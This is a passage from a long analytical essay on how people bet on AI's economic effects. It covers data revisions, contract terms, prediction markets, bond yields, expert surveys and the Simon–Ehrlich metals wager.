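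Trammell's argument doesn't rule out rapid GDP growth either. He thinks there is about an even chance that growth will eventually peak at more than ten times its present rate, which would be well above 15%. If GDP failed to reflect a physical boom, the boom might still count under the energy condition in Barnett and Sanders's bet, because energy totals don't depend on prices.

### Revised, missing and suspect data

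An economic statistic can be badly wrong when it is first published. The Bureau of Labor Statistics at first estimated that US employers added 29,000 jobs in September 2026. It raised the figure to 60,000 a month later (IndustryWeek, *October Jobs Report*, 2026) and cut it to 3,000 in December (REBusinessOnline, *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*). A bet that employers had added at least 50,000 jobs that month would have won only on the second figure.

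The last revision removed 57,000 jobs from a total of nearly 160 million, or 0.04%, which would hardly have affected a bet on the level of employment. Larger corrections come once a year, when the bureau checks its survey against tax records. Newsmax's *Trump Taps Matsumoto to Lead Labor Statistics Bureau* (2026) cites a preliminary estimate that the count for March 2025 was 911,000 too high, or only about 0.6%.

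The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of households and is revised much less. *U.S. Economy Adds 64,000 Jobs in November but Loses 105,000 in October* (Nelson, 2025) reported a rate of 4.6% for November 2025. A year later the bureau gave that month's rate as 4.5%, in a release quoted in PJ Media's *Friday's Jobs Report Cut 78,000 From Two Earlier Months* (2026).

Revisions have become a political issue. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July and took 258,000 off its figures for May and June. President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, and the bureau confirmed the dismissal (Axios, *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report*, 2025). Trump accused her of manipulating the numbers for political purposes but offered no evidence, according to The Tribune's *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics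 Commissioner, citing rigged jobs' numbers*.

The government then shut down from 1 October to 12 November, and the household survey stopped. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* confirms that there is no US unemployment rate for October 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this was the first time the Labor Department had failed to publish one. Fortune (2025) reported that McEntarfer wrote that there was no conspiracy. The bureau could collect payroll records from companies later, but it could not interview households retroactively.

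So far the evidence suggests that the statistics have been damaged but not faked. Only 64.0% of households responded to the survey in November 2025, the lowest rate on record. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said in Straight Arrow's *Trump claims US economic data is 'rigged'* that she and other experts were watching the figures closely and had seen no sign of tampering. Reason's *You Can Still Trust the BLS—for Now* (2025) argues that faking the figures would be hard, because more than 1,000 permanent staff work on them and outside analysts would notice totals that did not match their parts. It considers fewer reports and changes in their timing more likely. Brett Matsumoto, a bureau economist nominated by Trump, became commissioner in August 2026, according to the bureau's *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner*.

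### A yearly average with a month missing

Grilo and Manheim are betting on average unemployment in 2027, so a month of missing data, like October 2025, could affect the result. The bureau calculated its 2025 average from the other eleven months and warns that it is "not strictly comparable" with other years. A missing month hardly changes the average when unemployment is stable, but it could decide the bet if unemployment is rising fast.

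Suppose the rate is 4% in December 2026 and rises by 0.65 points every month in 2027. The average for the twelve months is

4 + 6.5 × 0.65 = 8.2%,

and Manheim wins. If the December figure is missing, the average of the other eleven months is 4 + 6 × 0.65 = 7.9%, and Grilo wins. If October is missing instead, the average is just over 8.0% and Manheim wins narrowly. Replacing a missing month with the average of its neighbours would avoid most of this trouble, but nobody can do that for December until the January figure arrives, and the bettors want to settle in January.

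In September 2025, a few weeks after McEntarfer's dismissal, a reader asked the two men what would happen without reliable data. Grilo said the bet would stand as long as FRED reported the rate, even if it was unreliable, and that they could agree on a similar source if FRED did not report it. Manheim suggested using an arbiter or calling off the bet if the agency stopped collecting data for political reasons. Grilo was willing to do that if they both agreed that the reliability or definition of the rate had changed significantly.

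This is a reasonable understanding between two people who trust each other, but it gives each of them a veto even when one is about to lose. Calling off the bet would also disadvantage Manheim, because a government is most tempted to suppress unemployment figures when they are very high, which is when Manheim would be about to win. A better clause would name a substitute in advance, such as an estimate from a Federal Reserve bank or the number of people claiming unemployment benefits, with a formula for converting claims into a rate.

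Missing data can also affect how much the loser pays. The shutdown left consumer price data for October 2025 incomplete as well, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) said it could not give users specific guidance on dealing with the missing figures. MacAskill and Moll adjust their stakes by the consumer price index, so they would need a rule if they settled in a month with no figure.

### When something other than AI moves the number

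A bet on a number pays out even if something other than AI moved it. The simplest protection against this is to set an extreme threshold, such as deBoer's 18% for unemployment, but then any smaller effect that AI has doesn't count.

Measuring growth from the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions, but it can also exclude a real AI boom. Suppose the collapse of AI shares causes a crisis in which GDP per capita falls from 100 to 90, and better AI then raises it by 25% in one year. It reaches 112.5, only 12.5% above the previous peak, and the fast-growth side loses. A peak rule does not help in a bet on high unemployment, because a recession pushes the rate towards the threshold.

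Bettors can also exclude particular causes, such as wars and pandemics, but someone then has to establish what happened. Rees and Pinker excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome of their bet depended on the origin of COVID-19. Economic causes are even harder to separate. After twenty years of study, economists still disagree about how many American factory jobs were lost to Chinese imports in the 2000s.

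A clause such as "caused by AI" would also be difficult to apply. Manheim thought that unemployment could rise whether AI companies succeeded or failed. AI would in a sense be the cause either way, but job losses from a stock market crash would hardly vindicate someone who expected machines to take people's jobs. An arbiter could settle this only if the bettors had written down which kind of cause they meant.

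A bet that combines indicators avoids the need to judge causes. Output and employment normally fall together in a recession and rise together in a boom, so a believer in automation could bet that in some year real GDP will grow by at least 5% while the number of people with jobs falls. Weaker versions have happened, as in 2003, when US output grew by almost 3% while payrolls shrank slightly. But no calendar year since 1948 has combined 5% growth with falling employment.

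The drawback is that the believer has to be right about both growth and employment. If she thinks such growth has a 30% chance of happening, and that employment has a 40% chance of falling if it does, the chance of both is 12%. She would need odds of more than 7 to 1 to expect a gain. She would lose if AI created a boom with plenty of jobs, or if it destroyed jobs without raising measured output. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a safer measure than total employment.

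DeBoer's offer works the opposite way, since he loses if any one condition fails. Requiring three or four to fail in the same year would have protected him better against events unrelated to AI, though a deep enough recession could still cause that many to fail.

### Getting the loser to pay

Most of these bets rely on the loser to pay voluntarily. That works best when the loser's reputation is worth more than the stake and everyone will know who lost. Caplan and Karnofsky's terms require the loser to pay and publicly concede within three months of a clear result. MacAskill and Moll's terms set no such deadline and do not cover the death of a bettor.

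Caplan also bet Barnett that world output would not exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% before 2043. They set the stakes as amounts of the S&P 500 share index bought in July 2023, because Caplan thought a fixed $2,000 would be trivial if Barnett turned out to be right. This also means that each of them can buy the shares at the start and keep them, so the loser can pay by handing them over, whatever the market does. However, nothing stops either of them from selling the shares early.

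Escrow removes that temptation by having a third party hold the money, but the bettors have to trust that party for years and can't use the money in the meantime. People who bet on Long Bets accept this and pay their stakes when they make the bet.

Grilo and Manheim's deferred donation avoids both problems, and the winner can ask for a receipt. But a loser who donates every year anyway can count the donation as part of his usual giving. He then gives up only the choice of charity, so the bet is a weaker test of what he believes.

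English law made bets void for more than 160 years, but since September 2007 the Gambling Act 2005 has allowed people to enforce them in court. A court would still ask whether both sides meant to be legally bound. In *Jones v Vernon's Pools* (1938), a man who said he had sent in a winning football coupon lost his claim because the coupon made the arrangement binding in honour only. Moll teaches in London and MacAskill works in Oxford, so English law might well govern their bet, and calling it an "honor commitment" could prevent either of them from suing.

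American law varies by state and is generally less helpful. New York treats a bet on any "unknown or contingent event" as unlawful and the contract as void. Someone who has paid can sue the winner, or whoever is holding the stakes, to get the money back, so escrow is not a complete solution there. Virginia, where Caplan teaches, also makes wagers void. A lawsuit over $1,000 would cost too much to be worthwhile anywhere, but the law could matter to Ho, who has $200,000 at risk.

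### A checklist of terms

- **Series:** the table or series code, and whether to use seasonally adjusted figures.
- **Release:** which estimate counts, how to handle a close result, and whether later revisions matter.
- **Missing data:** how to fill a gap, which source to use instead, and when to call off the bet.
- **Changed definitions:** whether to follow the agency's new method or keep the old one.
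- **Starting point:** the previous year, the previous peak or a fixed date.
- **Other causes:** which events do not count, or a plain statement that the cause is irrelevant.
- **Arbiter:** a named person with at least one substitute, and how sure they must be.
- **Death or incapacity:** whether the debt passes to heirs or disappears.
- **Payment:** the deadline, the recipient, any adjustment for inflation, and proof of payment.
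- **Legal status:** whether the bet is a contract or a matter of honour, and which country's or state's law applies.

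## Would markets or scored forecasts do the job better?

When MacAskill and Moll agreed to bet at 4 to 1, outsiders learned roughly whether each of them put the probability above or below 20%. A public market with thousands of traders, or a survey of a hundred experts' probabilities, could reveal much more. The main alternatives to a private bet differ in who takes part, what they reveal and how far ahead they work.

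| Method | Who takes part | What outsiders learn | How far ahead it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bet | A few named people | Which side each takes at one threshold | Decades, if the parties trust each other |
| Prediction market | Mostly anonymous traders | A price that changes by the hour | Well for months, poorly for years |
| Bonds and shares | Nearly everyone with savings | A price that mixes AI with everything else | Up to 30 years |
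| Survey or forecasting tournament | People the organisers choose | Each group's probabilities and reasons | Any distance, but nobody can check accuracy before the deadline |

### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who pays 60 cents for a contract breaks even on average if the event has a 60% chance of happening, so traders read the price as a forecast. The best-known real-money markets are Kalshi, which a US federal regulator supervises, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency.

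Kalshi has a market similar to Brynjolfsson and Gordon's bet. On 18 November 2026, its traders gave a 60% chance that US productivity would grow by more than 2% a year from 2026 to 2031, and a 36% chance that it would grow by more than 2.5%, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Gives 60% Odds to U.S. Productivity Growth Above 2% a Year* (2026). These prices imply a median of about 2.2%. That is well above the 1.5% a year averaged from 2007 to 2019, but it equals the average since 1947, so these traders did not expect AI to push productivity growth above its long-run rate.

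The prices at the two thresholds also show how uncertain the traders are. If their beliefs follow a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.8 percentage points. According to the latest official figures, productivity grew 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, so Brynjolfsson needs only about 1% a year until the end of 2029 to win. As a rough estimate, the Kalshi curve gives him about a 90% chance. The 14 unpaid forecasters on Metaculus had given him 66% in August, before those figures came out.

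Kalshi traders were far more pessimistic about unemployment. Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk* reports that, around the start of June 2026, they gave a 60% chance that the US rate would pass 8% before 2030 and a 47% chance that it would pass 9%. A single month above the threshold would be enough, whereas Manheim needs the rate to average above 8% for all of 2027.

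### Why long-dated prices drift

Tied-up money can distort the price of any long-dated contract, as it probably did with some of Manifold's prices on deBoer's conditions. Suppose a trader is certain that unemployment will stay below 8%, and a contract that pays $1 if it passes 8% costs 10 cents. She can buy the other side for 90 cents and collect $1 after three and a half years, a return of 3.1% a year. If her savings earn 5%, she won't make the trade, so the price can stay at 10 cents even if everyone thinks the chance is zero.

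More generally, let *r* be the yearly return on other investments, *T* the number of years until the contract pays and *p* the trader's probability. If the contract earns no interest, she will buy it only at a price below

*p* / (1 + *r*)^*T*,

and she will bet against it only at a price above

1 − (1 − *p*) / (1 + *r*)^*T*.

She does nothing at any price in between. The range is 8 to 24 cents when *r* is 5%, *T* is 3.5 years and *p* is 10%. For a contract on MacAskill and Moll's 15% year, with seven years to run, someone who put the chance at 20% would do nothing at any price from 14 to 43 cents. Kalshi began to pay interest on open positions in 2024, which narrows the range but doesn't eliminate it for traders who expect a higher return from shares.

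Tied-up money could therefore explain a price of 20 cents for unemployment above 8%, but it could hardly explain a price of 60 cents. Someone who gave the event a 10% chance could have bet against it for 40 cents and expected to get back 90 cents on average. Past recessions don't explain the price either, because only four of the twelve US recessions since 1948 pushed the monthly rate above 8%. Even if a recession before 2030 were certain, that record would justify a probability of only about a third. The traders must have expected AI or something else to make the next downturn unusually bad, or else too few people who disagreed with them were trading.

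### Who is trading?

Trading is probably thin. By 13 May 2026, only 813 people had traded in Polymarket's market on how high US unemployment would go that year, with a volume of $393,000, according to Struct's *How high will US unemployment go in 2026?*. The volume on the Federal Reserve's December decision alone was about forty times as large, at $16.3 million a month before the meeting, according to the Rio Times' *Fed Hike Odds Rise to 77% After Jobs Report* (2026).

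Accrue's *Will US unemployment reach at least 10.0% in 2026?* shows that on 4 June, Polymarket traders gave a 6% chance that unemployment would reach 10% before the end of 2026. The rate was a little over 4%, and the only comparable jump since 1948 came at the start of the pandemic. A 94-cent bet against unemployment reaching 10% would earn over 6% by January if it won. But the largest position among the top traders on Accrue's list was worth about $200, so either few people had noticed the opportunity or the market was too small to be worth their time.

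Most of the money on these exchanges is bet on other subjects. Kalshi handled about $142 billion of trades in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of it in bets that combine several outcomes (Gouker 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*). In January, sport made up 81% of Kalshi's volume and 37% of Polymarket's (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday*). Alexander, who had promoted prediction markets for years, complained in the same post that they had become mostly "degenerate gambling". He still trusted the prices on big political questions with thousands of traders and millions of dollars behind them. Few long-dated questions about AI and the economy attract that many traders and that much money.

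One that comes closer is Kalshi's market on an AI-driven economic crisis. In February 2026 an investment research firm, Citrini Research, published a scenario in which AI agents take over white-collar work, the newly unemployed default on their mortgages and share prices crash. Kalshi's contract pays if at least three of five things happen by July 2028:

- the unemployment rate exceeds 10%
- the S&P 500 falls by more than 30%
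- house prices fall by more than 10% in a year in any of six large cities
- labour's share of national income drops below 50%
- consumer prices are lower than a year earlier.

In March, Kalshi's news site reported a price of just over 30%, up from about 10% at first, with more than $14 million traded. However, none of the five conditions mentions AI, so the contract is at least partly a bet on an ordinary financial crisis. The crisis of 2008–09 would have met three of the conditions, through falling share prices, house prices and consumer prices, and unemployment peaked at exactly 10.0%.

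### What interest rates might show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look at the bond market, which is much bigger. They argue that if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth or human extinction, long-term real interest rates would already be high. People who expect to be much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, and less saving and more borrowing push interest rates up.

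A standard formula for the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their own spending, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. The factor *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If *θ* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%.

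Nobody is certain of a boom, but even a modest chance of one should be visible. Suppose investors see a one in five chance that people will be four times as rich in ten years, and otherwise expect growth of 2% a year. A bond that pays $1 in ten years is then worth

0.905 × (0.8 × 0.820 + 0.2 × 0.25) = $0.64

today. The first factor is ten years of impatience, and 0.820 and 0.25 are the values of a future dollar in the normal case and in the boom. At that price, the bond yields 4.6% a year, compared with 3.0% if nobody expected a boom. A one in five chance of extinction within the ten years would raise the yield to 5.3%.

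When Chow and his colleagues first made the argument in early 2023, real rates were much too low for investors to be expecting either outcome soon. They concluded that transformative AI was probably further off than its believers thought, or else the bond market was badly wrong. An investor who thinks the market is wrong can bet on higher rates and profit as soon as others agree with her, which could be years before any catastrophe. That avoids the problem of collecting from Carl after the end of the world, but she has to guess when other investors will change their minds.

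Interest rates are hard to interpret because the prospect of a boom and the prospect of extinction both raise them, as in Karnofsky's feast-or-famine bet, and so do many unrelated things. The Rio Times reports that traders raised the odds of a Federal Reserve rate increase in November 2026 after a strong jobs report. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres also push rates up, even if growth stays ordinary. The formula also treats the whole economy as one typical person, but workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which would hold rates down just as AI became more powerful.

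Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell for ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds, and they stayed lower for weeks. Yields should have risen if each release had made explosive growth or extinction look more likely. In the economists' model, the fall in yields means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or gave less weight to extreme outcomes, good and bad.

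A model release moves prices only if it surprises people, so yields could fall after the release of a better model because investors had expected something more impressive. They could also fall because worried workers saved more, which would reverse the conclusion. Labs released few major models in those two years, and inflation figures and central bank decisions also move yields over several weeks. The study is good evidence that investors did not see each release as a step towards explosive growth, but weaker evidence about what they did believe.

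### Options and a bet on a crash

When Kwa turned down Grilo's energy bet, he thought financial markets would probably offer better odds on such an unlikely event. One way to get such odds is to buy a call option, which gives its owner the right to buy something at a fixed price. Suppose a share fund costs $100, and the right to buy it for $200 in three years costs 50 cents. If an AI boom takes the fund to $220, the option pays $20, or forty times its cost, so the buyer needs only a 2.5% chance of that to break even. Under Grilo's terms, the break-even chance was 25%. A clearing house also guarantees the option's payment, so the buyer doesn't have to trust an opponent.

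The option pays out if share prices rise high enough, whatever the cause, so a speculative bubble would do as well as a real boom. The buyer gets nothing if the fund reaches only $195, if the boom starts in the fourth year, or if most of the profits go to companies whose shares the fund doesn't hold. Kwa forecast energy consumption, so he could have been right and still lost his money.

Two members of the Effective Altruism Forum made a private bet on the opposite outcome. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Marcus Abramovitch agreed to pay Remmelt $25,000 if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026, and Remmelt agreed to pay him $5,000 if it didn't. Remmelt would break even on average if the chance of a crash was one in six. Unusually, both men published their own probabilities. Remmelt put the chance of a crash at about 25% and Abramovitch at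 about 4%, so Remmelt expected to gain $2,500 and Abramovitch $3,800.

As Remmelt and Abramovitch defined it, a crash required at least two of the following:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter until the end of 2026.

None of this came close to happening. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* pointed out in early 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, eight times the threshold. They also calculated that both companies had probably passed their 2026 thresholds within about two months. If so, even a collapse at Nvidia could satisfy only one condition. Remmelt had already lowered his estimate to one in eight, which meant he expected to lose money, and Abramovitch asked him to pay.

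The terms did not match Remmelt's forecast well. He thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment while customers kept paying for their subscriptions, but the two men bet on revenue. AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. Kalshi traders had given the S&P 500 a 72% chance of passing 8,000 that year, and by 20 November they gave it 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026). However, share prices did not affect the outcome of the bet. A put option on AI shares, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, would have matched Remmelt's forecast better.

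### Asking for the numbers directly

Researchers can also ask people for probabilities and score them later. A common penalty is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes in a 10% chance expects a penalty of 0.09 if she says 10% and 0.13 if she says 30%, so she does best by reporting her true belief. She needs no opponent and no money of her own. But researchers can't score a long-run forecast, such as one for 2050, until that date arrives.

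The survey by Karger and colleagues is the most informative attempt so far for the US economy. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Experts earned $100 an hour, plus the chance of a $500 prize for the best explanations. Nobody earned more for being accurate, so respondents had less financial reason to be careful than bettors would. Still, the questions are precise enough for someone to score the answers eventually.

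| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, after rapid AI progress by 2030 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, after rapid AI progress by 2030 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The "AI experts" in the table are the company employees and policy researchers combined. For the expert groups together, Karger and colleagues put growth after rapid progress at around 4% by 2050. They attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to ageing and other trends.

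The economists were much less certain than these medians suggest. Their pooled distributions for 2050 after rapid progress gave a one in ten chance of growth above 8.4% and about a one in seven chance of participation below 45%. A year of 15% growth would still be far out in the tail. The median economist also expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% after rapid progress, which is hard to reconcile with the Kalshi price unless unemployment spikes and falls back before then.

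Only about 2.5% of the invited experts ended up in the sample. The economists who took part were younger and had fewer citations than those who didn't, and only two came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference. A bigger worry is that respondents saw charts of past data while forecasting, which may have pulled their answers towards the trend.

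### Where the disagreement lies

Karger and colleagues split the variance of economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts to find out what the economists disagreed about. Most of the variance came from individual economists' uncertainty, with 78.7% due to uncertainty about growth within a given AI scenario and 4.9% due to uncertainty about which scenario would happen. The rest came from disagreement between economists, with 16.1% due to different views about growth within the same scenario and only 0.3% due to different views about how likely each scenario was.

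The last figure is so small because most economists don't expect rapid AI progress to change growth very much. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 20% or more, and a quarter put it at 6.7% or less. But if rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds little more than a tenth of a point to the overall growth forecast. For someone who expects rapid progress to bring growth of 20%, the same change in probability would add more than two points. The result is therefore convincing about economists but less so about AI insiders with extreme growth forecasts, the people Cunningham had in mind when he argued that the dispute was about AI itself.

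The scenarios were also broad, so two people who both assumed "rapid" progress may have imagined different AI systems. The researchers checked the written explanations and found that people who departed from the description mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics than it described. Another Forecasting Research Institute panel gave rapid progress a higher chance in February 2026, but its economic forecasts were hardly different. This supports the main finding, since it suggests that people can become more optimistic about AI without expecting much more growth.

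### A bet with a refund

If people disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, they should bet on that directly. Suppose Carl gives rapid AI progress by 2030 a 40% chance, and thinks it would then have a 15% chance of pushing growth above 5% a year. Nora gives rapid progress only a 10% chance but thinks it would have a 60% chance of pushing growth that high. Leaving aside fast growth without such AI, they give the same overall probability:

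0.40 × 0.15 = 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%.

They have no reason to bet on GDP alone, although they disagree about both AI and economics. A conditional bet would let them bet on the economics:

> Nora stakes $1,000 and Carl stakes $1,500. At the end of 2030, three named judges decide whether AI matches the survey's description of rapid progress. If at least two say no, the bet is cancelled and both get their stakes back. If at least two say yes, Nora wins if US real GDP growth averages more than 5% a year from 2031 to 2035, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Otherwise Carl wins.

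Let *a* be the chance that the judges say yes, and *p* the chance of fast growth if they do. Nora's expected gain is

*a* × $2,500 × (*p* − 0.40),

because her break-even probability is 1,000/2,500. Her view of *a* changes how much she expects to gain but not which side she should take. By her own estimates she gains 0.10 × $2,500 × 0.20 = $50, and Carl, by his, gains 0.40 × $2,500 × 0.25 = $250.

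The refund clause requires somebody to judge what AI can do, which is the problem that official statistics were meant to avoid. This is less risky here than in a bet on AGI, because in 2030 Nora and Carl should both hope the judges decide that AI is capable enough. Each expects to win after that, so they would have a reason to argue only if one of them had changed their mind about growth by then. They could also promise to pay later instead of putting up money in 2026, so that they lose nothing if, as is likely, the bet is called off.

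### Paying people to argue

Another way to settle the dispute would be to pay the two camps to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts, as Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) recounts. Participants read each other's arguments and could win rewards for correctly predicting what the other group would say, which gave them a reason to understand its case. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The superforecasters' median probability fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the AI experts' began and ended at 25%.

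The participants had dozens of other questions, so perhaps they hadn't spent enough time on this one. The institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over two months, each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either. The collaboration focused on the risk of catastrophe, so it doesn't directly test whether long debate would bring people closer on growth.

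The Asterisk article, by a sceptic of explosive growth, blames the weakness of the arguments themselves. Its main example is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth passes 20% and keeps rising under some assumptions but stays normal under others. A reader can accept the model and still choose the assumptions that fit what she already believed.

To raise a superforecaster's probability of explosive growth from 5% to 25%, evidence would have to be about 6.3 times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3, so the odds would have to rise by a factor of 19/3. A model that can produce either world from reasonable assumptions is far weaker evidence than that. Several years of unusually fast productivity growth might be strong enough, but a two-month debate is too short to observe them.

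## What does a settled bet prove?

Take an onlooker who can't decide between two views of the bet on 15% growth. One view gives fast growth by the end of 2033 a 40% chance, the other gives it 2%, and she considers the two views equally likely to be right. If fast growth comes, her confidence in the first view should rise from 50% to

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02) = 95%.

If it doesn't come, her confidence should fall only to

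0.60 / (0.60 + 0.98) = 38%.

Fast growth would be much stronger evidence than its absence, because it is twenty times as likely on the first view as on the second, while its absence is only 1.6 times as likely on the second view as on the first. Even people who hold the first view think they will probably lose. The onlooker, who averages the two views, gives fast growth a 21% chance, so she will probably wait until 2034 and learn little.

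She would learn more from several bets with nearer dates. Say there are five, each on a different milestone due within two or three years, and the first view gives each milestone a 40% chance while the second gives it 10%. A single failure lowers her confidence in the first view only to 40%. But if the results are independent and all five milestones fail, it falls to

0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.9⁵) = 12%.

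If two of the five succeed, it rises to 83%. She also gets her answer years earlier. The gain is smaller if the results are correlated, and five bets that all depend on the same recession provide little more evidence than one.

The calculations also assume that the two views imply different chances of the outcome, which was doubtful in the best-known bet about the future of the economy.

### Five metals

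In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet on resource prices with anyone who believed that the world was running out of resources. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb*, accepted along with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. According to a newspaper column by Meadows (1991), Ehrlich's group chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy. Simon would pay them the difference if those quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and they would pay him if the metals cost less.

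In October 1990, Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, the real price of the basket of metals had fallen by 36%. The cheque was for more than 36% of the original $1,000 because it was in 1990 dollars, and $1,000 at the start of the bet was worth about $1,600 by then. Simon won because the basket still cost roughly $1,000 while other prices had risen by some 60%.

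These terms were riskier for Simon than for Ehrlich. *Better lucky than good*, a paper in financial economics, treats the bet as a short sale, as if Simon had sold the basket in 1980 and promised to buy it back ten years later. Simon's possible loss had no limit, while Ehrlich's group could lose no more than the basket was worth. The contract would have been void if the United States had been at war on 24 September 1990. Iraq had invaded Kuwait the month before, and American troops were already in Saudi Arabia, but fighting between American and Iraqi forces did not begin until January 1991.

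Ehrlich said the bet didn't mean anything. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive, and he was more worried about the planet's shrinking capacity to absorb the damage people do. Simon offered to bet again for $20,000. Many of Simon's admirers cited the result as proof that scarcity was no longer a serious problem.

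Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, tested that interpretation by working out who would win the same bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods and Simon the rest. The decade they bet on was one of the fifteen worst for Ehrlich.

That is good evidence that Simon was lucky in his dates, but weaker evidence that Ehrlich had the better side. The 99 periods overlap heavily, since 1980–90 and 1981–91 share nine years, and the data contain only ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite McClintick and Emmett's earlier count, in which Simon would have won five decades out of ten by large margins. Kiel and colleagues say Ehrlich would have won "by a wide margin" overall, but his average gain was 12.8% over ten years, or 1.2% a year. At even odds, the two men seem to have had roughly equal chances of winning.

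HumanProgress, which shares Simon's optimism, reran the test using the price of the basket divided by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers, and Simon won 54.2% of the periods. Leaving out years in which the United States was at war raised his share to 69.9%. Dividing by wages is defensible as a measure of what people can afford, but Simon and Ehrlich had agreed to adjust for inflation. Leaving out war years is harder to defend because it extends a clause about a single day to 37 years, including years of the War on Terror, when metal prices rose steeply.

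Prices were also a poor measure of what Ehrlich and Simon disagreed about. A metal can become cheaper because of a recession, a cartel's collapse or falling energy costs even as the amount left in the ground shrinks. Metal prices were high in 1980 partly because the oil shock of 1979 had made mining and smelting expensive. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, adds that prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to one another, not how scarce they are in total. He thinks that neither man showed any skill and that Simon was lucky.

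If the theory that resources were running out was right, the basket might have had a 60% chance of becoming more expensive by 1990, compared with 40% if the opposite theory was right. Simon's famous win should then have lowered an undecided onlooker's confidence in Ehrlich's theory only slightly, from 50% to 40%.

Meadows reports an argument that Ehrlich should have chosen a physical measure, such as the quality of mined ore or the capital needed to produce a ton of metal. She notes that such figures were not easy to find. Bettors on AI make a similar compromise when they accept GDP as their measure.

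Simon and Ehrlich each preferred the measures that suited their own argument. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature, fertile cropland per person and deaths from AIDS. *Care to Wager Again* (Desrochers and colleagues, 2021) examines the offer, which Simon refused. He said he had wanted to bet on how well Olympic athletes would perform, and was being offered a bet on the weather or the condition of the track. He meant that human welfare was what mattered, and that it could improve while many of those trends worsened. He would have lost on eleven of the fifteen trends if he had accepted.

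The result of a later bet on scarcity was less likely to be due to luck. *The Bet* (Sabin, 2013) recounts that the investment banker Matthew Simmons bet $5,000 in 2005 that oil would average more than $200 a barrel in 2010, over three times its price at the time. Oil averaged $80. If the forecast had an 80% chance of coming true under Simmons's view of oil supplies and a 2% chance under the rival view, an undecided onlooker's confidence in his view should have dropped from 50% to 17%. A sceptic's win is much more informative when the believer was confident.

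### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached by a set deadline. They offered even odds if the deadline was the start of 2026, or 3 to 1 in their own favour if it was the start of 2030.

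The table sets each milestone beside what Barnett wrote about it some months later, when he looked back at the offer.

| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| Above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or one costing $1 billion in rented hardware | Likely in time if computing power kept doubling every six months |
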